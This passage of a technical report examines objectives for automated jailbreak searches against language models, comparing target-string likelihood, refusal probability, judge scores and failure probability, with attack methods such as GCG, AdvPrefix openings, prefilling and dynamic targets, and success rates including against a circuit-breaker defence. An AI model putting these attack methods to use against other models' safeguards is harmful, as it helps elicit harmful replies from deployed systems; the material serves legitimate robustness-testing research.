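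The equality also fails if the score measures severity, because a score of 0.5 then means that a reply is mildly harmful rather than that it has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. The expected score can still be sensible to maximise, but it is the same for a prompt that always produces mild harm as for one that produces severe harm half the time.

If the judge is sound, the tester can rank prompts by p(x) before deciding how many attempts to allow. The chance of at least one failure in K samples, 1 − (1 − p(x))^K, rises with p(x) for any K, so the choice of K does not change the order.

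### Consistent objectives

Geisler and colleagues also want an objective to be consistent, a standard they take from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). That paper examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It found attacks that weakened all thirteen, though nearly every defence had already survived attacks designed specifically against it. To find an adversarial example, an attacker maximises a loss function, which should be high when the classifier is wrong. Researchers already knew that some loss functions are hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that the loss function may be a poor proxy for success, so the attack can fail even with an optimiser that always finds the highest value. They list this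 problem among the lessons of five of the thirteen cases.

They therefore ask for loss functions whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. This is a stricter requirement than the one in the thought experiment with the all-powerful optimiser, and the robustness value is guaranteed to meet only the weaker one. Because the value is sound, an optimiser that always finds the lowest value will find a violation if any input has a negative value. But a lower value does not always mean that the input is closer to a violation. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, for example, built a small system in which the value leads a search away from the failing corner.

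Failure probability meets the stricter standard, though mostly by definition. When a model samples its replies, a stronger attack is one more likely to succeed, and p(x) is that likelihood. Geisler and colleagues call their objective only asymptotically consistent, presumably because a search must rely on estimates from a few replies.

Two invented prompts show how other measures can go wrong. Each can lead to a refusal, a harmful reply, or hollow compliance, in which the model appears to agree but gives no real help. Prompt A leads to a refusal with probability 0.90, hollow compliance with probability 0.09, and a harmful reply with probability 0.01. For prompt B, these probabilities are 0.30, 0.695, and 0.005. Suppose that only the hollow replies open with the target phrase, such as "Sure, here is", and that the judge scores refusals 0, hollow replies 0.2, and harmful replies 1.

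| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B | Ranked closer to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-string likelihood | 0.09 | 0.695 | B |
| Refusal probability | 0.90 | 0.30 | B |
| Mean judge score | 0.028 | 0.144 | B |
| Failure probability | 0.010 | 0.005 | A |

The mean judge score is 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.028 for A and 0.695 × 0.2 + 0.005 = 0.144 for B. A search guided by any of the first three measures would strongly favor B over A, although B is half as likely to produce a failure. With 100 sampled replies, the tester would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply from A and a 39 percent chance from B.

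The judge identifies every harmful reply and gives the hollow ones a low score, but hollow replies are so much more common that their score would have to be below about 0.008 for the mean to rank A first. A judge could give hollow replies 0.2 and still be calibrated on a mixed collection if one in five such replies in it were harmful.

Given enough samples, a strict judge that scores hollow replies 0 would rank the prompts correctly. But if the tester draws only ten replies from each prompt, there is about an 86 percent chance that none of the twenty will be harmful, and both estimates will be zero, which is the flat region again. The measures that rank the prompts wrongly are attractive because they differ visibly between prompts even when failures are too rare to sample. Only experiments can show how often such reversals happen in real models.

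### What failure probability does not restore

In STL, the sign of a number determines whether a requirement is met. The probability p(x) of a harmful reply to prompt x can't serve this purpose, because it is never negative and, for most language models, never zero. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so if the sampler can draw any token, every finite reply has a positive probability after every prompt. If even one harmful reply fits within the length limit, p(x) is above zero even for a question about the weather, and "the model never produces a harmful reply" is false for every prompt. Some samplers discard the least probable tokens, which can make p(x) exactly zero, but the verdict then depends on the sampler's cutoff. Greedy decoding makes p(x) either 0 or 1, which gives a verdict but no measure of how close the model is to failure.

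Otherwise, the tester has to choose the highest acceptable failure probability t. Logics for random systems already work this way. Kapoor and colleagues use one called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which an engineer can require that the probability of ever reaching a harmful state be at most, say, 0.01. To get a signed number like a robustness value, one could take

r(x) = log t − log p(x).

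This formula was devised for this report as an illustration. Its value is positive if the prompt's failure rate is below the threshold t and negative if it is above. With base-10 logarithms and t = 0.001, a prompt that fails once in 100,000 replies scores 2, and one that fails once in 100 scores −1.

The choice of t affects the verdict but not the search, since changing t shifts every prompt's value by the same amount. The choice depends partly on how many people use the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that scale, one failure per million replies means about 2,500 failures a day. Someone also has to choose a speed limit, but that limit is part of the requirement, whereas here the tester must first define a harmful reply and then decide how often the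 model may produce one.

The size of r(x) does give a guarantee, though not the one a tester would want. If r(x) is 2, any change that alters each reply's probability by a factor of less than 100 leaves the verdict unchanged, because p(x) is a sum of those probabilities and can change by no more than the same factor. This closely resembles the theorem of Fainekos and Pappas, with the largest change in any reply's log-probability replacing the largest gap between two signals.

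But tiny changes to a prompt fall outside such a neighbourhood. Adding "in French" makes almost every English reply far more than 100 times less likely, even if the model is as safe in French as in English. No bound connects the number of edits to the change in p(x), so a value of 2 guarantees nothing about a prompt that differs by one word. Kapoor and colleagues put each request into 18 jailbreak templates and kept the highest probability of harm among the branches they followed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.004 to 0.907 with the same requests. The templates change the prompt much more than a one-word edit does, but a low probability of harm for the plain request did not protect against them. The STL guarantee also covers traces, not inputs, but a control engineer can often bound how far a disturbance moves the trace.

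STL's rules for combining requirements do not carry over either. Suppose that a reply fails if it reveals a password or insults the user, and that each happens in 30 percent of replies. The failure probability is 0.3 if the same replies do both, and 0.6 if no reply does both. We cannot tell which case holds from the two separate probabilities, and with t = 0.5 the two cases get different verdicts because 0.3 is below t and 0.6 is above it.

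In STL, the rule for "and" gives the combined requirement the smaller of the two values of r, and this never overstates the margin. Copying that rule here would overstate it by up to log 2, or about 0.3, and the error grows with more requirements. If t is 0.001 and a model has ten kinds of failure with a probability of 0.0005 each, every requirement passes with a value of 0.3, but the chance of some failure can be as high as 0.005, which gives −0.7.

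When only a combination counts as a failure, such as revealing a password and also the account it belongs to, the separate probabilities are even less informative. A model may often reveal each one but never both in the same reply. In practice, the tester can judge each sampled reply against the whole requirement and then take the probability of failure. This gives the right answer, but the tester can't calculate it from earlier measurements of the parts.

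### Failure probability partway through a reply

A reply appears one token at a time, so the same question makes sense at every step: given the prompt and the text so far, how likely is the finished reply to be a failure? Liu and colleagues call the answer the prefix value function. For a finished reply it is 1 or 0, and before the first token it is p(x). In between, it follows a simple recursion. If v is the function and s is the text so far,

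v(s) = Σ over next tokens a of P(a | s) · v(s followed by a).

For example, suppose the next token is "First" with probability 0.2 or "Sorry" with probability 0.8, and the reply will fail with probability 0.5 after "First" and never after "Sorry". The value v before that token is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and after it v is either 0.5 or 0. On average v does not change from one token to the next, but each token gives more information about how the reply will end.

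This explains how target-string likelihood can mislead. If every reply begins with one of several non-overlapping openings, then

p(x) = Σ over openings o of P(o | x) · v(x, o).

In the two-prompt example, the target phrase has probability 0.09 after prompt A and 0.695 after prompt B, but v, the chance of harm after the phrase, is zero in both cases, so all the harm comes through another opening. Target-string likelihood includes P(o | x) for only one opening and leaves out v. It would rank prompts correctly if v after the phrase were the same positive number for every prompt and every harmful reply began with the phrase.

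Researchers who simulate rare events in physics and climate science call this function the committor. It is the probability that a system, starting from its present state, reaches one region before another. For a language model, the two regions are the finished harmful replies and the finished harmless ones. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, this function is a value function, meaning the total reward expected from a given state onwards. Geisler and colleagues show that their expected score is a value function if the model's only reward is the judge's score, given at the end of the reply.

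The partial-reply failure probability also appears in a sampling method for language models, described by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. The method extends a set of partial replies, using a "twist function" to score how promising each one is, and copies the promising ones and drops the others along the way. They prove that the best twist function is proportional to the expected score of the finished reply, given the partial reply. If the finished reply scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the best twist function is the partial-reply failure probability, up to a constant factor.

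Several fields have arrived at the same ideal guide, and they share the same difficulty with it. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) studies algorithms that run many simulations, discard those that are not heading towards the rare event and restart from those that are. The best possible score for the algorithm it uses is the committor, which is the probability of the rare event from each state, because it gives the least variable estimate of the event's probability. But anyone who had the committor would already know what the algorithm is meant to find out.

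They learn an approximation from simulations, use it to produce more rare events, and if necessary learn again from those. A few observed events were enough to learn a very efficient score in two test systems, one with two dimensions and the other a model of the atmosphere with six variables. A partial reply is much more complicated than six numbers, so Liu and colleagues sort partial replies by the language model's internal activations, which can contain information about how safe the finished reply will be.

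Checking such an approximation is difficult when failures are rare. Lucente and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, which is 1 or 0. If the true probability is q and the prediction is q̂, its expected value is

q(1 − q) + (q̂ − q)².

With q = 0.01, a correct prediction gets 0.0099 and a prediction of 0.2 gets 0.046, so the score detects a large overestimate. But a predictor that always outputs zero gets 0.0100, almost the same score as the correct one, even though its output is flat and therefore useless as a guide.

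A poor approximation does less damage in estimation than in a search. Zhao et al. and Liu et al. both prove that their estimates remain unbiased whatever guide they use, because the final step corrects for it. A bad guide still makes the estimate noisier, and Lucente et al. warn that a mediocre one can make the results appear biased in practice. Falsification has no such correction. A judge can still check the reply at the end, but this will not recover failures the search missed because the guide led it to the wrong prompts.

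### How expected harmfulness relates to likelihood

Raising the likelihood of a chosen reply and raising the expected harmfulness of all replies look like different approaches. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, prove an identity that connects them. Let s be the part of the prompt that the search can change, and let ψ(y) be the harmfulness of reply y, which is never negative and does not depend on s. The expected harmfulness is

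h(s) = Σ_y P(y | s) · ψ(y).

Now reweight the replies by their harmfulness, so that a reply's new probability is

π(y | s) = P(y | s) · ψ(y) / h(s).

Dividing by h(s) makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and requires h(s) to be above zero. If ψ is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise, h(s) is the failure probability, and π is simply the distribution of the model's replies given that they are failures. The identity is

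∇ log h(s) = Σ_y π(y | s) · ∇ log P(y | s),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to s. In words, the direction that raises the log of expected harmfulness fastest is the average of the directions that raise the log-likelihood of each reply, weighted by π.

The proof takes three steps. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity, so

∇ log h(s) = Σ_y ψ(y) · ∇P(y | s) / h(s).

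By the same rule, ∇P(y | s) equals P(y | s) · ∇ log P(y | s). Substituting this gives

∇ log h(s) = Σ_y [P(y | s) · ψ(y) / h(s)] · ∇ log P(y | s),

and the expression in square brackets is π(y | s). The proof assumes that the probabilities vary smoothly with s and that changing s does not make any reply possible or impossible. Since prompts consist of whole tokens, s has to be the blended version that testers use for computing gradients.

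Suppose a model has two harmful replies to a request, F with probability 0.008 and G with probability 0.002, so 80 percent of its harmful replies are F and 20 percent are G. A small change to the prompt then makes F 1 percent more likely and G 2 percent less likely. The weighted average of these changes is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percent, which matches the rise in the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.01004. A search targeting G would reject this change, while one targeting F would accept it.

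At any given prompt, maximising the likelihood of a target therefore points in the right direction on average, if the targets come from the model's own harmful replies in the right proportions. Those proportions change with the prompt, so the identity holds only one step at a time, and a target that suited the first prompt may not suit the hundredth. It also may not suit another model, whose harmful replies can be worded differently.

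The identity does not show how to obtain such targets. When failures are rare, almost none of the sampled replies are harmful, and Xu and colleagues point out that estimating the gradient of expected harmfulness from these replies gives little or no information. A target written in advance gives a usable gradient from the first step, even if no one has seen the model fail.

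## Target-string likelihood and experiments that replace it

The target that testers write in advance is usually not a whole reply. It is an opening in which the model agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of what the user asked for. The rest of the reply is left open. If the opening consists of the tokens o₁ to oₙ and x is the prompt, the search minimises the loss

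loss(x) = −log P(o | x) = −Σ_i log P(o_i | x, o₁, …, o_{i−1}).

The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin with the target string, and grows as that opening becomes less likely. Suppose an opening has four tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. With natural logarithms they contribute 6.91, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, for a loss of 7.34. Nearly all of it comes from the first token, so the search mostly raises the probability that the model starts by agreeing.

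People who wrote jailbreaks by hand were already telling models to begin with "sure". Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this idea into an objective for automated search. They decided against targeting a complete harmful reply because many different replies would do, and the model might be more likely to give one of the others. They also decided against a single word of agreement, because a prompt can get a "sure" by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. They chose an opening that agrees and repeats the request, expecting that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

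Their optimiser, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds tokens to the request. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens, computes the loss for a batch of the resulting prompts and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. On Vicuna, a small open model, it elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Prompts optimised on small open models also worked on some commercial models of the time, with success rates of up to 84 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1 percent on Claude.

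The objective gives a usable gradient before the model has ever failed. It also takes little compute, because the model can process the whole opening in one pass without generating any text, whereas a judge may have to read hundreds of tokens of a reply to tell whether it is harmful.

### Likely openings with harmless endings

Target-string likelihood ignores what follows the opening, so a search can find a prompt that scores well but still gets a harmless reply. Geisler and colleagues show this with Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a prompt that made the model begin with the target opening more than 60 percent of the time, but the rest of the reply was harmless and almost mocking of the request.

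To see how common this is, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran GCG with the usual objective on 50 harmful requests and four models, and labelled the 800 resulting replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90 percent of the attacks failed on each model, but the type of failure varied by model. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but it either stopped after the opening or continued with something useless. One of the paper's examples of a useless reply gives advice on planting seeds in response to a request about planting a bomb.

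Zhu and colleagues then grouped the attacks by their final loss. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and useless replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80 percent in every group. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the opening into the model's reply and letting the model continue. This brings the loss to zero, the best any optimiser could achieve. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate did not rise significantly, so the optimiser can't be the main problem. A prompt might also change how the model continues after the opening, but the objective does not reward that.

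Even the likelihood of the opening can poorly predict whether the model will produce it. Suppose that after one prompt, the opening's first token has a probability of 0.4, its later tokens are nearly certain, and a token that starts a refusal has a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.92, and greedy decoding gives a refusal. After another prompt, the opening's first token has a probability of 0.6 and one later token has a probability of 0.5. The loss is higher, at 1.20, but greedy decoding starts to comply. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that noticed such reversals and attributed them to the first token. One of the papers they cite, *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024), objects that GCG keeps only the prompt with the lowest loss and so overlooks many others that could work as attacks.

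The objective also does not reward failures that begin differently from the target string. Llama 3 often starts its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened the start of the target from "Sure, here" to "Here", the search reached lower losses and succeeded more often. Geisler and colleagues found replies in which the model refused in its first sentences but then answered.

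They also traced, step by step, one successful attack on Llama 3 that used a search scoring replies instead of the opening. A sampled reply was harmful at step 7, and the greedy reply was harmful at step 17. The loss of the standard opening fell at first but rose again after the greedy reply had become harmful. Harmful replies were becoming more frequent during that rise, which the old measure would count as movement away from failure.

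### Choosing a better opening

Zhu and colleagues kept the form of the objective and replaced the opening, choosing a new one for each combination of model and request. Their method, AdvPrefix, looks for openings that are already fairly likely and that the model tends to complete harmfully when they are prefilled. It ranks each candidate by

log(likelihood) + 20 × log(share of completions judged harmful).

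With a weight of 1 instead of 20, this would rank openings by the product of likelihood and harmful share, which is roughly each opening's contribution to the failure probability before the search begins. With a weight of 20, doubling the harmful share counts as much as multiplying the likelihood by 2²⁰, or about a million. That is reasonable if the optimiser can greatly raise the likelihood of an opening but has little control over what follows it.

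The table gives the percentage of successful attacks when GCG could add 20 or 40 tokens to the request.

| Model | Usual opening, 20 tokens | Usual opening, 40 tokens | Selected opening, 20 tokens | Selected opening, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 9.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

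On the three newer models, doubling the number of tokens made little difference with the usual opening but raised the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points with the selected ones. Extra search helps only if the objective is a good one. The largest gain came from letting the optimiser write the whole prompt instead of adding to the request. The success rate on Llama 3 was then 14 percent with the usual opening and 80 percent with the selected one. On Gemma 2, letting the optimiser write the whole prompt reduced the success rate with the usual opening to 7 percent, because more of the replies were useless.

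The experiment used the same judge, a prompted language model, to select the openings and measure the results, which is a weakness. However, Zhu and colleagues report similar relative gains with three other judges. When Geisler and colleagues tried the selected openings on all 200 of HarmBench's standard behaviours, using HarmBench's judge, the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 35 to 70 percent, so the improvement does not depend on the original judge. The improvement concerns compliance more than real danger, though. Zhu and colleagues note that none of their models gave materially harmful information that was not already available on the internet.

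### Scoring the replies

Geisler and colleagues also tested their proposed objective, the expected judge score. To estimate it, their search uses up to four replies at each step: one that starts with the usual opening, the greedy reply, a randomly sampled reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search tries to make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The full method adds a small constant so that the weights still work when all the replies are harmless or all are harmful.

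The old objective is a special case of this one, in which the only reply is the fixed opening and its score is always 1. Geisler and colleagues could therefore change the objective in GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD) while keeping the rest of each optimiser and its settings. PGD adjusts blends of tokens and converts them back into whole tokens. The table shows success rates in percent on the 200 HarmBench behaviours, judged from the greedy reply.

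| Model | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, expected score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The expected score did better in all ten comparisons, but the gain varied widely. On Llama 2 it was 24 points with GCG and only 5 with PGD. The optimiser matters too. On Llama 3, replacing GCG with PGD under the old objective raised the success rate from 35 to 57 percent. This 22-point increase is more than half of what GCG gained from the new objective.

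Part of the improvement may come from extra computation. The GCG searches in the table ran for the same number of steps, but a step with the new objective took 9.4 times as long on average, because the model has to generate replies and the judge has to score them. Geisler and colleagues therefore also ran the old objective for 5,000 steps instead of 500, on two models and 50 of the behaviours. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better at most running times.

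The judge is a harder problem. The GCG searches used HarmBench's main judge both to guide the search and to measure success. For PGD, Geisler and colleagues guided the search with a smaller HarmBench judge. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the smaller judge rated 96 percent of 128-token replies as harmful, while the main judge rated 70 percent as harmful. With the old objective, the figures were 66 and 58 percent, a much smaller gap. The search guided by the smaller judge apparently favored replies which that judge overrated.

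The new objective still did better on that model by the main judge's count. On Llama 3, it did worse at 128 tokens (48 percent against 55) and better only when the judge was given 512 tokens, as in the table. Both judges come from the same benchmark, so verdicts from two unrelated judges might differ more.

Geisler and colleagues tested GCG on a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breaking, which trains a model to break off when it begins to produce harmful content. GCG succeeded on 2 percent of the behaviours with the fixed opening and on 23 percent with the expected score. When they then replaced the usual opening with harmful replies obtained from the undefended model, the success rate rose to 50 percent.

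That last figure covers only requests on which their attack had succeeded against the undefended model. If these are the 73 percent in the table, 50 percent of them is about 37 percent of all 200 requests. But the search succeeded on 48 percent when they started it from AdvPrefix openings, and they don't mark that figure as restricted in the same way. The defence is therefore much weaker than the first result suggests, although the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies.

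### Ranking edits and finding directions

In each step, GCG uses the gradient of its objective to choose which edits to try, then uses the objective's value to rank 512 edited prompts. Geisler and colleagues varied the objective separately for these two uses on Llama 3. Random edits ranked by the new objective did far better than the original GCG, which uses the old objective for both. Edits chosen with the old gradient also worked well when ranked by the new objective.

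The gradient helped, since random edits always did worse than gradient-guided ones under the same ranking. But with hundreds of varied candidates to choose from, rough guidance was enough, and most of the benefit came from selecting the better prompts.

Another of their experiments tested which replies the new objective needs. With only the fixed opening, GCG succeeded on 35 percent of the behaviours. Adding a randomly sampled reply barely helped, giving 36 percent. Adding the most likely harmful reply found so far gave 56 percent, and the full method, which also includes the greedy reply, gave 73 percent. Early in a search, a random reply is nearly always a refusal, so it serves only as an example to avoid. A harmful reply the model has produced is a much better target than one a tester has made up, as the reweighting identity of Xu and colleagues would suggest.

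### Targets that change during the search

The same identity suggests that a good target for the first prompt may be a bad one later. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use likelihood as the objective but change the target each round. They sample replies from the model under the current prompt, and a scorer chooses one that is harmful and relevant. The search then spends up to ten iterations making the first 20 tokens of that reply more likely. In one of their examples on Llama 3, the sampled targets were refusals or borderline replies in the early rounds, and the first clearly harmful one appeared in round 8.

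They compared this method with several others on 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published. Each search had 300 iterations. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Objective | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening (GCG) | 42 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| AdvPrefix openings | 25 | 33 | 21 | 37 |
| Expected score | 27 | 54 | 64 | 65 |
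| Changing targets | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 |

The changing targets are only one of several possible reasons for the impressive result in the last row. The method also lengthens its addition to the prompt when progress stalls, and it samples more replies when none of them makes a good target. It uses a different kind of optimiser from GCG, and COLD-Attack, which uses that same kind with a fixed opening, averaged 47 percent across the four models. GPT-4o scored replies both to choose targets and to measure success. A request also counts as a success if any reply generated for evaluation during the search passes, which favours a method that generates a new one in every round. Computing time does not explain the result, since on Llama 3 the method took 3.7 hours and GCG took 16.1.

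The other rows are harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments. On Llama 3, the expected score and the AdvPrefix openings both did worse than the fixed opening, whereas Geisler and colleagues found that each doubled the success rate. Xiu and colleagues allowed only 300 iterations, compared with 500 for Geisler and colleagues and 1,000 for Zhu and colleagues. A search that depends on the model's own harmful replies can't gain much until it finds one, so a short run may put it at a disadvantage.

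GCG with a fixed opening succeeded on 27 percent of requests for Vicuna here and on 86 percent of HarmBench behaviours in the study by Geisler and colleagues. The two studies used different requests, judges and software, so success rates from different papers are not comparable even when the objective and the optimiser have the same name.

Xiu and colleagues also ran their method on 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, with no limit on rounds, and it eventually succeeded on every request. The median request took fewer than ten rounds on 31 models. But 30 models had at least one request that took more than 30 rounds, and the longest search took 926. With a limit of 30 rounds, those requests would have counted as evidence of robustness.

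### Changing only the score

*ECHO* (October 2026) contains the experiment most similar to those on control systems, in which researchers change only the score. Wu, Huang and colleagues built a search that changes individual words in a request, sends the variants to the model and continues from the highest-scoring ones. They ran it on Llama 2 7B with 100 AdvBench requests and four scores. The first was random, the second counted how many of the request's keywords appeared in the reply, and the third was the likelihood of "Sure, here is". The fourth came from HarmSig, a small language model that reads the whole reply and rates its harmfulness between 0 and 1.

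| Score used in the search | Mean StrongREJECT score | HarmBench success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.062 | 1% | 74 |
| Keywords | 0.099 | 2% | 74 |
| Target-string likelihood | 0.253 | 8% | 82 |
| Response-level score (HarmSig) | 0.793 | 59% | 82 |

Target-string likelihood did better than random, so it carries some information about where failures are. The response-level score did far better in almost exactly the same time, so unequal computing power does not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues also avoided using one judge for everything by training HarmSig on 29,744 replies rated by three larger language models and measuring success with the StrongREJECT scorer and HarmBench's classifier.

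However, they had tuned the search for HarmSig by choosing how often it makes each kind of edit to maximise HarmSig's score. Another of their experiments indicates how much this could matter, because a simpler version of the search, without the tuning and two other refinements, still had a success rate of 48 percent with HarmSig, six times what target-string likelihood achieved with the full search. HarmSig was not sufficient by itself, though, as its success rate with simulated annealing was only 5 percent.

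The likelihood in this comparison is also a weak version of the usual objective. Wu and colleagues describe it as the exact objective of GCG, but their target stops after "Sure, here is". Zou and colleagues had found that targets worked best when they also repeated the request. A short opening is easier to obtain without harmful content. The search rejects edits that remove the request's keywords, so it can't simply change the subject, but a longer target might still have done better than 8 percent.

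Each score both guides the search and picks which prompt to return at the end. The search tries up to 1,000 prompts per request, and some may have produced harmful replies but ranked too low on target-string likelihood to be returned. An STL formula would have caught such failures because it checks every run. Running a judge over all the replies from the four searches would separate the failures a search never found from those it found but did not return. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the gap between 8 and 59 percent comes from each use of the score.

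Wu and colleagues also had two annotators, who did not see the automated scores, read 200 replies that the full search had obtained from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. They judged 70.5 and 72.5 percent of the replies to be successful attacks, and HarmBench's classifier had counted 71 percent. The annotators agreed with each other on 95 percent of the replies. The search therefore did not succeed mainly by exploiting the classifier's errors, at least on these two models. The check did not include replies found with the other three scores, or any from Llama 2 7B, the model in the table.

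All of these models are small by current standards, and researchers can run them on their own machines. Wu and colleagues also tested prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B against GPT-5.4, a commercial model. By HarmBench's count, the top-ranked prompt for each request never succeeded, and the best of 25 succeeded for 10 percent of the requests. This tests whether the prompts transfer between models. It is still unknown how well either objective would work in a search on GPT-5.4 itself.

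### Interpreting a low success rate

If a search guided by target-string likelihood finds a reply that the judge correctly labels harmful, the failure is real regardless of how the search found it. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The optimiser may never have made the target opening likely, or it may have succeeded but the model continued harmlessly. The model may also fail readily after a different opening that the search did not reward.

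The final loss helps distinguish these cases. A high loss means the optimiser was too weak or the opening was unnatural for that model. If the loss is close to zero and the replies are harmless, the model is safe after that opening. A tester could have learned this with much less compute by prefilling the opening. Neither result rules out failures after other openings.

The objective's popularity makes this worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the usual openings, either to avoid them or to correct themselves after using them. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritize removing this kind of failure. The high success rates with other openings fit that explanation but do not prove it. If it is right, a low success rate with the usual openings partly reflects training on those openings.

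The usual opening can also hide differences in robustness between models. With that opening and 20 added tokens, the four models that Zhu and colleagues tested had attack success rates between 11 and 17 percent and looked about equally robust. When the objective accepted any of four selected openings, the rates were 26 percent for Llama 2, 40 percent for Gemma 2, 54 percent for Llama 3 and 60 percent for Llama 3.1.

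The apparent value of a defence can change even more. In the experiments of Geisler and colleagues, circuit breaking cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 35 to 2 percent with the fixed opening, a 94 percent reduction. With the expected score, the rate fell from 73 to 23 percent, a 68 percent reduction. When the search also started from AdvPrefix openings, it fell from 81 to 48 percent, a 41 percent reduction.

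## Refusal probability as a measure of closeness to failure

A tester who optimises target-string likelihood has to guess how a harmful reply will begin. Refusals are easier to predict, because most models use a few stock phrases to decline. A search can therefore aim to lower the probability of refusal instead, without specifying how the reply should begin. This approach assumes that a model that does not refuse will give a harmful reply.

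### Three ways to measure refusal

The most direct measure is the share of sampled replies that are refusals. Testers commonly recognise refusals by searching for fixed phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and count a reply as a refusal if any appears anywhere in it. Because the list also includes "I can't", this rule wrongly counts a harmful reply containing "I can't stress this enough" as a refusal. Sampling also recreates the flat region, because if a model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000, a sample of 100 replies will consist entirely of refusals about 99 percent of the time.

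Arditi and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not require generating replies. They noticed that each model begins most of its refusals with one or two particular tokens, so they add up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply. If R is the set of refusal tokens and p_t is the probability of token t,

P_refusal = Σ over t in R of p_t.

They then take the log-odds,

L = log(P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal)).

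Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" with probability 0.90, "As" with probability 0.05, and something else with probability 0.05. If "I" and "As" are the refusal tokens, P_refusal is 0.95 and L is log 19, or 2.94. If an edit to the prompt changes the probability of "I" to 0.60 and of "As" to 0.10, P_refusal falls to 0.70 and L to 0.85. L is zero when P_refusal is 0.5. When Arditi and colleagues assembled their data, they dropped harmful requests with L below zero and harmless ones with L above zero.

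L has a sign and a size, as a robustness value does, but its sign does not reliably show whether the model will refuse. Suppose the refusal tokens "I" and "As" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and "Sure" has 0.45. L is then 0.20, yet greedy decoding starts with "Sure". The refusal tokens are also ambiguous. For Llama 3 the set contains only "I", from "I cannot", but one of the Llama 3 replies printed in the same paper begins "I'm happy to help!"

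The third measure uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, r, is called the refusal direction. A tester can score a new prompt with activations h by how far it lies along r:

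projection = (h · r) / |r|.

Later papers use variants of this score. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between h and r, which does not depend on the size of the activations. *EmoRSS* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless but emotionally worded requests, divides the projection by its standard deviation over ordinary requests, so that shifts towards refusal can be compared on a common scale.

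### Why the first tokens carry so much signal

Measuring refusal at a single token works because safety training has mostly changed how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues then compared each model with its version from before safety training, and found that the next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens of a harmful reply than at later ones.

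The opening of a reply also strongly affects the rest of it. Without safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1 percent, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. The same change reduced Gemma 7B's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Conversely, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from almost zero to more than 50 percent as the researchers supplied more of the opening tokens of a harmful answer.

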